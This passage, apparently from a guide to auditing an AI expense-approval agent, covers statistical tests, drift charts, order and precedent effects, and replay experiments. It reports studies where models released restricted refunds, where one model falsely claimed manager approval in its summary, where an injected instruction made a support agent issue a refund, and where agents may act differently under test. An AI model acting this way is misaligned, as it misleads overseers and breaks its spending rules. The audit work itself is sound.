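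JANUS confirmed no findings on samples from two public benchmarks, although SliceLine had found a slice of one of them with a 93% error rate. In a separate analysis of that benchmark, one property showed a difference of 36 points in the half of the data used for the search but 5 points in the held-out half. Such a drop is typical when someone picks the most striking result from a long list.

The decoys had no advantage over ordinary statistics. Benjamini–Hochberg, with p-values from an exact shuffling test and the same held-out check, confirmed the same six properties in the lookup task and none in the benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues then shuffled the errors so that any finding would be false. JANUS still confirmed at least one finding in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the highest rate by more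 than half. An auditor who can calculate valid p-values should therefore prefer Benjamini–Hochberg.

Finding no departure in a small sample is weak evidence that none exists. In simulations of the three audits, which had 115 to 160 cases each, JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it in about 80% of runs. The invented company's log is much larger, but a slice of 63 requests is still small, and an agent that over-approved 15% of the time in a slice that size would quite possibly go undetected.

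Any shuffling test on an approval log should shuffle over-approvals only among the requests that the rule doesn't let the agent approve. Over-approvals can occur only above the limit, so shuffling them across the whole log would make departments with many large requests look suspicious. If decisions within a session are related, the test should shuffle whole sessions.

### When a language model proposes the patterns

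An auditor could also ask a language model to study the agent and suggest what rule it follows. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such suggestions are true. Language models searched for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as the dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English. The researchers then tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries.

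Five methods that relied on the searching model's judgement had false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%, averaged over tasks. Asking the target model to describe its own behaviour was the worst method on the text tasks, where about 93% of the reported patterns were false. An approval agent's description of its own rule may be no more reliable.

To filter the suggestions, Madras and colleagues spent half of the queries on searching and half on testing, and measured the evidence with e-values. An e-value works like the winnings from a bet against luck. It starts at 1, and if there is no real pattern its expected value never exceeds 1, however long the betting continues. The searcher can therefore multiply together the results from successive batches, which isn't valid with p-values. With *L* hypotheses and a 10% target, the filter finds the largest *k* for which

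*k*-th largest e-value ≥ *L* / (0.10 × *k*),

and reports the top *k*. With 20 hypotheses, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, but ten findings need only 20 each. This guarantee holds however the hypotheses depend on one another, so it suits overlapping slices. The filter brought false discoveries down to about the 10% target, at the cost of 36% of the true ones.

Part of that loss arises because the searcher must fix *L* in advance. If it allows for 50 hypotheses and tests only 20, the bar is two and a half times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee valid, it restricts what the searcher can learn along the way. In DISCO's standard form, the searcher sees only a rough band for the strength of each hypothesis's evidence, never the target model's answers. It must also stop testing a hypothesis once the evidence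 is very strong or it has used up its turns.

On the text tasks, DISCO reported 7.4 patterns per run, of which 7.1 later replicated. The best of the five original methods found 3.0 with the filter and the same number of queries. A simpler test that treated each hypothesis separately did about as well as DISCO (7.9 replicated, with about 1% false) but lacks the guarantee. DISCO did poorly when the patterns were hard to guess, finding only about one per run in a task about mirror images.

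These methods need new answers from the target, which a fixed log can't provide. An auditor could treat each new week of decisions as a fresh batch, or run test requests through a copy of the agent. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that some patterns may hold only for the kind of query that produced them.

### When two rules fit the same log

None of these safeguards helps if two rules predict the same decision for every request in the log. In the earlier case, where only Marketing requests software between $500 and $800, the rules "Marketing may buy US software up to $800" and "anyone may buy US software up to $800" have the same fidelity in any held-out week and the same p-value.

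The agent might or might not approve US software in that range for each of the other seven departments, so 2⁷ = 128 different rules fit the log equally well. Surrogate software tends to pick the shortest one, which here is "anyone may buy US software up to $800", because checking the department wouldn't improve the fit. That rule is wrong, because the invented agent makes the exception only for Marketing.

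Rules that combine the evidence in different ways can also fit almost equally well. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, logical formulas with at most five conditions reproduced 86.0% of the models' decisions on average, and 16-word scorecards reproduced 88.8%. For spam, the two were within 0.3 percentage points of each other, even though a formula can make one word decisive while a scorecard lets several weak cues outweigh it. Gao and colleagues also tried three ways of reading the models' internal activity, which produced rules that used different variables but had average fidelity between 89.9% and 91.7% on four tasks.

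Another test used a small separate model to predict from the text alone which words would be active, and then applied the same scorecard. Extra training to imitate the original model's verdicts raised fidelity from 91.1% to 93.3%, but made the predictions of the active words less accurate. So a surrogate can match a model's decisions more closely while capturing the reasons for them less accurately.

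An auditor can show this uncertainty by fitting several surrogates, for instance to different random samples of sessions and with different fields left out. If they all contain the same exception, the log probably determines it. If their fidelity is similar but their rules differ, the auditor should report the alternatives and list the requests where they disagree, such as a $700 software request from Sales in the US. The auditor can then submit those requests to a copy of the agent.

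## Does the boundary change over time?

For eight weeks, the invented company's agent approved every travel request between 400 and 500 in the request's own currency. After the model update, it approved none for the remaining four weeks. Its approval rate for these requests over all 12 weeks was two-thirds, which was not the rate in any single week.

### Four explanations for a falling approval rate

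Suppose the company's weekly approval rate falls from 60% to 56%. The agent may have changed, but the same fall could come from different requests, a new written rule or a different order of cases. The log usually contains enough information to distinguish these causes.

| What changed | Pattern in the log | Fields that show it |
|---|---|---|
| Request mix | The expected approval rate falls too | Amount, category, department, region |
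| Written rule | Decisions fit the new policy version and not the old one | Policy version |
| Agent | Similar requests get different decisions after a certain date | Model version, prompt version, past cases retrieved |
| Order of cases | Similar requests get different decisions depending on what came before them | Session, position, batch |

Comparing each decision with the rule in force that day accounts for changes in the requests and in the rule. Changes in the agent can be harder to date. A vendor can edit the prompt without changing the model, and an agent with stored memory can draw on new material after every case. The log row shown earlier has no field for either, so the auditor should ask for the prompt version and a list of the past cases the agent retrieved for each decision. If a new model and a new policy are both introduced in week 9, the auditor can't use the dates to separate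 their effects.

### Finding the week of the change

A **control chart** plots a rate week by week and raises an alarm when it leaves a band around its usual value. For a usual rate *p* and *n* requests a week, the standard band is

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The invented agent decides 1,000 requests a week and normally approves 60% of them. One standard deviation is about 1.5 points, and the lower limit of the band is about 55.4%. Each week, 40 of the requests are for travel between 400 and 500. When the agent stops approving these in week 9, the overall rate drops 4 points to 56%, and the alarm doesn't go off. In about a third of the later weeks, chance would push the rate below the limit, but the alarm wouldn't show which requests the agent had stopped approving. Among those 40 requests, the approval rate falls from 100% to 0%.

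The chart becomes much more sensitive if the auditor plots the observed rate minus the expected rate, because this removes the effect of the request mix, which causes most of the weekly variation. If the agent normally over-approves about 12 requests in 1,000, the difference has a weekly standard deviation of about 0.34 points, so a 4-point drop is more than ten standard deviations. Where the rule doesn't cover a request, there is no expected rate to subtract, and the auditor has to rely on slices.

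The standard band has no width for a slice with a 100% approval rate. After 320 approvals in a row, the rule of three allows a true refusal rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, the chance of four or more refusals in a week of 40 requests is less than one in a thousand, so four refusals in a week is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. In week 9, the fourth travel request in the slice would trigger the alarm.

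The auditor doesn't know in advance which slice to watch. Charting all 192 combinations of department, category and region for 12 weeks takes 2,304 checks, which would produce about six false alarms at a threshold of three standard deviations. The combinations also average only five requests a week. Using six categories and five amount bands instead gives 30 slices, with about 33 requests each per week and about one false alarm in 12 weeks. The bands don't have to line up with the new limit. If a travel band from 300 to 500 held 80 requests, its approval rate would still fall by half.

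A **cumulative sum** adds up small shortfalls that would each be too small to trigger a control chart. With *p*₀ for the usual rate and *p̂ₜ* for the rate in week *t*, the sum is

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *p*₀ − *p̂ₜ* − *k*).

The allowance *k* is commonly half a standard deviation, and the alarm sounds when the sum passes about five standard deviations. For the overall approval rate, each week at 56% adds about 3.2 points to the sum. It reaches 3.2, 6.5 and then 9.7, passing the alarm level of 7.7 in week 11.

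The auditor can use control charts and cumulative sums as decisions arrive, and a **change-point fit** once the log is complete. For each week after which the rate could have changed, the fit estimates one approval rate before and another after, then selects the split that makes the logged decisions most probable. For the invented company's overall rate, splitting after week 8 gives 60% before and 56% after, a difference of about 4.2 standard errors. Because the fit tries 11 splits, the auditor should use simulation to check how often chance produces a difference that large, as in the search for a jump in amounts. In the travel slice, only the split after week 8 perfectly separates approvals from referrals. With exact dates, the auditor can narrow the change to the interval between the last approved booking and the first referred one, then check whether the model update falls within it.

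Under the new travel limit, the agent happens to make the decision the written rule requires for a €480 booking, worth $528. A chart of errors alone would show the agent improving on such requests, so the auditor should also chart the slice's approval rate.

### How long a recent window to use

An auditor who wants the agent's current rule needs recent decisions, but a short window may contain too few of them. At the end of week 9, the approval rate for the travel slice is 0% over the past week, 75% over the past four weeks and 87.5% over the past eight.

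With 40 travel requests a week, a one-week window is long enough. There are only about eight US Marketing software requests a week between $500 and $800. If the agent stopped approving those too, one week with no approvals would still be consistent with a true approval rate of up to 32%, and four such weeks with a rate of up to 10%.

Suppose the approval rate shifts by Δ and stays there. After *j* weeks, a window covering the last *w* weeks (*w* ≥ *j*) shows a shift of (*j*/*w*)Δ, with a standard error proportional to 1/√*w*. The shift divided by its standard error is therefore proportional to *j*/√*w*. This ratio is largest when *w* = *j*, so the best window starts at the change. If the log records a new model, prompt or policy version, the auditor should start the window there. Otherwise, it helps to run windows of several lengths, or to use the last 50 decisions in each slice instead of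 a fixed number of weeks.

The auditor also needs a reference to compare the window with. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) simulated an agent whose choice of tools drifted gradually, and tracked the drift with a detector that used the agent's own recent history as its reference. The detector's score peaked at 0.388 and then fell to 0.270, because the drifted behaviour had entered the history. A reference frozen before the drift avoids this, so for an approval log the auditor can use a fixed baseline period together with the written rule.

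### Do checks on single actions miss drift?

Fernandez makes the broader claim that a system which checks an agent's actions one at a time can't tell whether its behaviour has stayed within what the company originally authorised. Let *τ* be a sequence of actions, *A*₀ the set of acceptable sequences, and *g*(*τ*) a signal that equals 1 if any action in the sequence breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. In one pair of sequences from the simulation, low-risk tools made up 72% of the actions in the first and 26% in the second. Neither contained a forbidden action, so *g* = 0 for both, but only the first matched the original pattern. Any function of *g* gives the same answer for both, so none can identify *A*₀.

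The theorem assumes only that the checks judge each action by fixed rules, without considering the whole sequence. The result depends mostly on how Fernandez defines acceptable behaviour, as a property of a whole sequence, such as the share of low-risk tools. If "acceptable" meant only that a sequence contained no forbidden action, *g* would identify it perfectly. The theorem therefore establishes the unsurprising fact that a yes-or-no check on single actions can't measure a proportion.

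Whether this matters for an approval agent depends on how its decisions are checked. A check only of whether the agent may refer a request to a manager would pass every $450 train booking after week 9, but a comparison with the written rule would flag the first one. The theorem matters more where the rule allows either answer. If an agent approved 80% of "reasonable" hotel bookings in spring and 40% in summer, every decision might be defensible, and the change would be visible only in the approval rate.

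The experiments add little support. In Fernandez's simulation, neither check could have raised an alarm, because the agent's six tools included neither of the two forbidden ones, and the drift stopped at 5 levels of delegation when the limit was 10. In a later test in an agent framework called LangGraph, a program that picked tools according to preset probabilities replaced the language model. Another test ran the monitor in live workflow software, but the drift was again staged.

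In the main simulations, Fernandez's own monitor raised its alarm 80 to 208 steps after the drift began. (The abstract's figure of 258 counts from the start of the run.) The results show that a frozen reference can reveal a gradual change built into a simulation, but not how often deployed agents drift.

### Earlier cases in the same session

An agent's decisions can also depend on the order of its cases. Tian and colleagues compared pairs of ten-item queues that differed in only one earlier item, and found that a correct release made a later violation more likely.

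In the refund task, the seventh item was a refund above the agent's $200 limit that no manager had approved. The third item was either an ordinary refund or a "look-alike", which was also above the limit but had a named manager's approval, so the agent was right to pay it. Two other tasks followed the same pattern, one with files under legal hold and the other with software packages still in use. Tian and colleagues ran the tasks on 13 open-weight models from nine developers. Anyone can download these models' trained weights, and each is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

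All 13 models released the restricted item more often after a look-alike. Across the three tasks, the safe rate, which is the share of runs in which the model didn't release the item, fell from 94.5% to 47.1% for Nemotron-3.5, the most affected model, and from 99.5% to 76.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell by only 0.3 points for Seed-OSS-36B. Tian and colleagues tried up to three sampling settings per model and reported the one with the largest effect, so these figures are closer to worst cases than to averages.

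A separate test on refunds varied the amount of the look-alike. The table shows how often four of the models then wrongly paid a $2,400 refund.

| Look-alike paid earlier | Nemotron-3.5 | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Nemotron-Cascade-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| $210 | 10.4% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| $800 | 16.7% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 0% |
| $2,150 | 58.3% | 56.2% | 29.2% | 6.2% |
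| $3,000 | 66.7% | 55.2% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| $8,000 | 39.6% | 69.8% | 57.3% | 6.2% |

For all four models, paying a $2,150 refund correctly made the error much more likely than paying a $210 one did.

To find the mechanism, Tian and colleagues edited the models' histories. When they replaced the release of the look-alike with a skip and changed nothing else, the models became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. Three more look-alikes added little, and the effect persisted when the look-alike came eight items earlier.

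Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. It removed more of the effect than restating the rule did, where the two were compared. This suggests the models failed to apply the rule to each item. Writing the status also gives the model the answer, and as Tian and colleagues point out, a system that already has the status could block the action directly.

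The models' own accounts could mislead an auditor. After wrongly paying a $2,400 refund, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its summary that both large refunds had a manager's approval, although only the earlier $2,150 one did. When the earlier refund was an ordinary one, the same model noted that the $2,400 request exceeded the limit and lacked approval, and asked the user what to do.

The main experiments may overstate the risk for an approval agent because the models had to infer the rule from each item's record, rather than read it in the task prompt, and answered without extended reasoning. But the effect also appeared in a customer-service test where the policy stated the rule and the models could reason first. Nemotron-3.5 broke the rule in 5% of runs after an ordinary permitted change and in 62% after a look-alike. The increase for Qwen3.5-9B was only about 2 percentage points.

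Tian and colleagues also trained 11 of the models to imitate a model that showed very little of the effect. This raised the 11 models' safe rates after a look-alike to nearly 100%, so a model update may change or remove the effect.

Deciding clear cases first may not shift an agent's boundary. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decide three clear cases before a borderline refund or claim. It approved the borderline request 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the interval, −26.8 to +5.4 points, includes zero.

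### Adding position and preceding cases to the slices

These results mean that the approval probability may depend on the agent's history *h* as well as the request *x*, so we should write it as *p*(*x*, *h*). *Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method for recovering decision policies of this form and applies it to doctors' decisions on liver donation offers. The method assumes that the analyst sees everything the decision-maker saw, and that the decision-maker picks whatever seems best at the time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption can usually be verified. The method also needs the outcome of each decision, which an expense log may not record.

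A simpler approach is to treat the request's position in the session as another variable, like department or region, and to add columns for the previous decision and for whether the agent had already approved a similar request above the limit. Position alone isn't enough, because the tenth request may follow nine lunches in one session and a manager-approved laptop in another. The auditor can then compare over-approval rates for similar requests with and without an earlier approval above the limit. Employees often submit related requests together, so the compared requests should also come from the same department and be for the same type of purchase.

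The order of requests can change without anyone changing the agent. If the expense system starts sorting requests by amount, a $2,400 request without approval may regularly follow a $2,150 request that has approval. If the agent is affected by order, its over-approval rate could then rise in a week when the requests, policy and model are the same.

Resubmitted requests also need their own column. Tian and colleagues sent Nemotron-3.5 the same restricted item ten times, each time in a new session with a look-alike. The model released the restricted item at least once in about 75% of cases, compared with 18% when an ordinary item replaced the look-alike.

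### Past cases from memory

An agent that retrieves past cases can carry a precedent from one session to another. Yao and colleagues tested this with 65 borderline requests under nine public policies, such as Steam's refund rules. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw each request with three near-copies whose facts favoured either approval or denial. They showed the copies with "approve" decisions, "deny" decisions or no decisions. The table gives the approval rates for the new requests.

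| Decision shown on the past cases | Their facts favour approval | Their facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions on past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 42 points on average. But when no decisions were recorded, showing approvable past cases instead of deniable ones lowered the approval rate by 26 points, perhaps because the new request looked weak by comparison.

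The model approved 55.1% of the requests when it was given no past cases. When it was given correct past decisions, it approved 44.1% or 28.7%, depending on the kind of decisions. A company that added a memory of past decisions might see approvals fall even if every stored decision was correct. The boundary could keep moving as the memory grew, even if the model and policy versions stayed the same.

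The effect would probably be much smaller for most expenses. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, reversing their recorded decisions changed the approval rate by 9 points instead of 43. When such cases were used for requests that were mostly clear approvals or denials, the change was 4 points.

### Several requests in one prompt

Some systems save money by putting many cases in one prompt and asking the model for a list of verdicts. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested how much each verdict depends on the other cases. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 items in each of three tasks, both individually and in random batches of 25.

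When the models judged harmful comments and short exam answers, placing the same items in new random batches changed 11–22% of decisions. Rewording the instruction or renaming the item labels changed at most 8.4%. Four larger models (14 to 32 billion parameters) changed 6–15% of their decisions in new batches. The problem was hardly visible in accuracy, since the AUC against human labels was between 0.033 lower and 0.010 higher than when the models judged items one at a time.

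If a model gives an item a positive verdict in a share *p* of random batches, its verdicts in two such batches differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is 50% when *p* = 0.5 but 9.5% when *p* = 0.95, so verdicts on clear cases change much less often. Rating reviews by stars was easy for all five models, and a new batch changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions about whether a review deserved at least four stars.

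The order of the other items accounted for most of the variation, followed by the item's own position and which other items were in the batch. A majority vote over nine orders of the same batch still left 52–60% of the disagreements between batches. The model's earlier verdicts and the text of the other items both affected its decisions. When Xie and Alanwar replaced only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7–23% of decisions changed.

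Batching can also shift the overall rate. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it judged them alone and 31% when it judged them in batches. If an approval agent moved from single requests to batches in week 9, a similar shift could be mistaken for the effect of a new model. The log should therefore record which batch each request was in, the size of the batch and the request's place in it.

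None of the three tasks involved approving money. Comparing an amount with a limit is probably more like the easy star ratings, and judging a business purpose more like the harder tasks. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time, and note that storing the shared instructions for reuse avoids most of the extra cost.

### Quarter-end and time of day

An auditor may suspect that the agent is more lenient at the end of a quarter or late in the day. A language model doesn't get tired or have a budget to use up, so any such pattern must have another cause. The request may contain a timestamp, staff may write more urgent notes near a deadline, or longer queues may produce larger batches.

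Time of day can also be a proxy for region. At 9 a.m. in Berlin it is usually 3 a.m. in New York, so if the log uses New York time, many of the invented company's "night-time" requests come from the euro area. The agent would seem more generous at night only because it doesn't convert euros.

The auditor should write down the hypothesis before looking at the results, such as that over-approval is higher in the last two weeks of a quarter. The test should compare requests from the same region, category and amount band, with similar batch sizes. A 12-week log contains at most one quarter-end, so the auditor can't use it to separate a quarter-end effect from the effects of anything else that happened in those weeks, such as the model update. But its 60 working days are enough to compare mornings with afternoons on the same day.

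## How is a suspected departure confirmed and its cause found?

If only Marketing buys US software for between $500 and $800, the invented company's log can't show whether the agent would approve the same purchase for Sales. An auditor who has a copy of the agent can find out with a replay. They take a logged $700 request from Marketing, change the department to Sales, and leave the policy text and every other fact the same. They then run both versions through the copy several times and compare the approval rates.

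Suppose the copy approves the Marketing version in all 10 runs and the Sales version in none. The 95% Wilson intervals for the two rates are 72–100% and 0–28%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The versions differ only in the department, so the department changed the decision. This eliminates the rule "anyone may buy US software up to $800", which fitted the log equally well. If the auditor also tries the other six departments, the results will single out one of the 128 rules that fitted the log, at least for a $700 request.

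### Why the original request needs new runs too

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, set out the logic of this test for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. If *G*(*x*) is the model's answer to request *x*, and *x*′ differs from *x* in one fact, then *G*(*x*) − *G*(*x*′) is the effect of that fact. One run of each version is enough. For an agent that answers partly at random, the effect is a difference between two probabilities,

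effect = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*′),

and the auditor has to estimate both from repeated runs.

The auditor needs to run the original version as well as the altered one, even though this doubles the number of runs, because the logged decision may have been a fluke. Suppose the agent approves a certain kind of request 30% of the time, and the auditor picks one that it happened to approve. Even if the alteration had no effect, the agent would fail to approve the altered version 70% of the time, and the alteration would seem to be the cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding the step at which an agent's task went wrong, avoids this error with a "paired placebo". It replays the agent's original action with fresh random samples and subtracts that result from the result of the altered action.

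The auditor should also hold the agent's history fixed. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps everything before one decision unchanged, edits only the text the model sees at that point, and samples several answers for each version. Rerunning the whole session would be harder to interpret, since two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

An alternative that takes less work is to give the log to a language model and ask what caused the decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that on one benchmark of failed agent runs, the best method picked the responsible step only about 14% of the time. In the paper's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and a support agent obeys it. The agent decided on the refund one step before issuing it, so it's easy to blame the issuing step by mistake.

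### Finding a cutoff by halving

Replay can also locate a cutoff where the log has few requests. Suppose the auditor knows that the agent approves a US software request from Marketing for $500 and refers one for $1,000. The auditor submits the same request for $750. If the agent approves it, the cutoff is above $750, and if it doesn't, the cutoff is below. Each answer halves the remaining range, so *k* queries reduce it to 500/2ᵏ dollars, or about $8 after six queries.

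The table shows the search for the invented agent, with amounts rounded down to whole dollars.

| Query | Amount | Decision | Cutoff lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $750 | Approve | $750 and $1,000 |
| 2 | $875 | Refer | $750 and $875 |
| 3 | $812 | Refer | $750 and $812 |
| 4 | $781 | Approve | $781 and $812 |
| 5 | $796 | Approve | $796 and $812 |
| 6 | $804 | Refer | $796 and $804 |
| 7 | $800 | Approve | $800 and $804 |

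The log already showed that this cutoff was between $797 and $804, but only because Marketing had made 100 software requests between $500 and $800. Repeatedly halving the range would have taken the same seven queries even in a slice with no logged requests.

Halving works badly if the agent is inconsistent, because one atypical answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half. In the euro-area slice, where the cutoff is $550 and *w* is $20, the agent approves a $540 request 62% of the time. Even if the auditor ran that request nine times and took the majority decision, the search would go the wrong way in about 22% of attempts.

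For such an agent, it's better to spread the queries around the likely cutoff and fit the logistic curve. A query at the cutoff contributes 0.25/*w*² to the information about *c*, so *n* of them give a standard error of about 2*w*/√*n*. The auditor would need about 256 queries to get a 95% interval of plus or minus $5.

Halving also assumes there is only one cutoff. If the agent approved requests up to $600, referred those from $600 to $700 and approved again up to $800, the search would find one of these changes and miss the other two. A few extra queries spread evenly over the range would make such a pattern much easier to notice.

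### Changing several facts at once

Changing one fact at a time can miss facts that substitute for each other. An earlier section suggested that the agent might approve software up to $800 because the employee's note mentions an urgent campaign deadline. A **factorial design** tests this by running every combination of the facts in question. The table gives the number of approvals in 10 runs of a $700 US software request for three possible agents.

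| Version of the request | Only the department matters | Only the deadline matters | Either one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, deadline in the note | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Marketing, no deadline | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Sales, deadline in the note | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Sales, no deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the logged request came from Marketing and mentioned a deadline. If either fact is enough for approval, changing only the department or removing only the deadline makes no difference. From those two tests, the auditor would wrongly conclude that neither fact matters. Only the last row shows that both do. The invented agent's results match the first column.

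The interaction between the two facts is the effect of the department when the note mentions a deadline, minus its effect when the note doesn't. This is 0 for the first two agents, and 0 − 1 = −1 for the third.

A factorial design also uses every run to estimate each effect. All 40 runs help estimate the effect of the department (20 with Marketing, 20 with Sales), and the same 40 help estimate the effect of the note. But each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of versions. Eight facts would need 256 versions, so the auditor should use the log to choose a few promising facts to test.

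The same approach can show whether the agent ignores the currency or has a separate $550 limit for the euro area. The auditor can rewrite the price in the €480 monitor request as $528, which is worth the same. An agent with a regional limit would approve both versions at similar rates. The invented agent approves the euro version in 15 of 20 runs and the dollar version in 4 of 20, so it is comparing the number with 500 and ignoring the currency.

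### When a replay can mislead

Some altered requests contradict themselves. If the auditor changes the department from Marketing to Sales but the note still mentions Marketing's spring campaign, the agent may refer the request because of the mismatch. The auditor can avoid this by giving both versions a neutral note, such as "annual licence". When the auditor changes an amount, the receipt has to change too.

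Because precedents can change a decision, a replay also needs the earlier cases in the session and any past cases the agent retrieved. *ReplayRCA*'s software repeats every recorded action and checks that each result is byte-for-byte identical before it alters anything. That works in a simulated environment, but an expense agent looks up company records that may have changed since the original decision. The log must therefore save the results of each lookup so that the auditor can give the agent the saved copies during the replay.

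The old version of the model may no longer be available for testing. To confirm that the week 9 update caused the invented company's new travel limit, the auditor would run a $450 train booking from week 8 through the old and new versions with the same prompt. If the vendor has retired the old version, the auditor can still show that the current agent refers the booking, but the log is the only evidence of what the old one did. Companies can prepare for this by running a fixed set of test requests before each update and keeping the results.

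An agent may behave differently if it detects a test. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, placed their test requests in a realistic workplace chat to reduce this risk. An auditor can also replay logged requests unaltered to a copy of the agent and compare its decisions with the log. The deployed agent approved all 100 of Marketing's US software requests between $500 and $800, so if the copy approves only 70% of them, the copy or the test setting differs from the real one. A matching rate is some evidence that the agent hasn't detected the test, but it might still detect the altered requests.

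### Can an auditor find a flaw by queries alone?

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this on models in which they had planted flaws. They used data from a large stroke trial to train eight models that predicted either death or a combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. They then made three copies of each model, each with one flaw, for a total of 32 models, 24 of them flawed. The flaw was a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

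The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could send made-up patients to a model and read the predictions, but it couldn't see the model's code or weights. It audited each model three times without knowing which models had flaws.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models rather than 72 runs, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 80–99%. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found the flaw in all 24 models.

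Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports with a program, and 655 (60%) failed a check they had set in advance. For steps and subgroups, the check required an effect of at least 0.25 in the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Liu and Yang then sorted the failures.

| Reports that failed the check | Number |
|---|---|
| Real on average, but smaller than the check required | 412 |
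| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most failed reports described something real but minor, and 15% of all checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find. Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. But it also listed problems in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and the first problem passed the check in only 6 of those runs. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model has a flaw therefore can't rely on the first problem listed. Liu and Yang recommend that the language model propose problems and a program check each one before a person reads it.

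The comparison favours the script, because its programmers knew what kinds of flaw to look for. However, Astra's prompt also listed those kinds, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would find an unexpected kind of flaw. An expense auditor can write a script to find familiar departures, such as a shifted limit or an unconverted currency, but a language model will probably be more useful for finding unfamiliar ones.

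Approval agents are also harder to query than these clinical models. Each clinical model returned an exact number, so two queries were enough to reveal a shift of 1 in the log-odds. In an approval agent, the same shift might raise the approval rate from 50% to 73%. The auditor would need about 66 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the 5% significance level.

### Influences that no column records

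An agent may also respond to the name on a request, the way an employee writes, or pressure in a note. Researchers have tested all three with pairs of requests meant to differ only in the feature being tested.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, the mortgage study described earlier, gave Google's Gemma-3 model 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair had the same finances but different names, one common among White Americans and the other among Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with names common among White Americans and 27.13% of those with names common among Black Americans.

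The decision differed in only 22 pairs. In 12 of them the model approved only the applicant with the White-associated name, and in 10 it approved only the other applicant. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired decisions, uses only these 22 pairs to test for an uneven split. If names made no systematic difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would occur with probability 1 − C(22, 11)/2²², or 83%. The 95% interval for the difference in approval rates runs from about −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, so any average effect in this test was small.

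Cook and Kazinnik found clear racial differences in the recommendations of open-weight models from 2024. Mistral's model, for example, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants than for White applicants with the same credit score, mainly at scores below 600. Cook and Kazinnik's simplest prompt stated the applicant's race, while the Gemma-3 study only implied it through names, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much models have improved.

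Equal approval rates also don't show that the model ignores names under every prompt. In a further experiment, another model searched for instructions that would create a gap. With the most effective one, Gemma-3 approved 37.6% of applicants with White-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. That instruction told the model to consider names but didn't mention race. Two other instructions mentioned neither names nor race and produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 points. Paired test results apply only to the policy text that was tested, so a company that edits its text should repeat the tests.

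**Writing style.** *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used complaints about US financial companies. Two language models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, one for every combination of two ages, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and the decision model JEV then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy and money.

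In a test on 1,000 new complaints, those written in the style of older, college-educated or better-off people did slightly better, though no group difference in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time, depending on the system. These differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the group averages, so an audit that compared only averages would have missed them.

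Priest also checked that the systems responded to the content of the complaints. One set of edits added a documented bank error, and another attributed the problem to the customer's own mistake or to agreed terms. The difference between these two versions was 49 to 387 times the system's biggest style gap.

Some of the disagreement had other causes. When GPT-4o-mini judged identical texts again, 97.2% of its decisions matched the earlier ones. The rewrites also weren't always faithful. Two other models compared them with the originals and flagged important factual changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of them. When Priest excluded the flagged rewrites, GPT-4o-mini still disagreed with itself about 94% as often as before, so altered facts probably explain little of the instability. An auditor who rewrites employees' notes should include similar checks.

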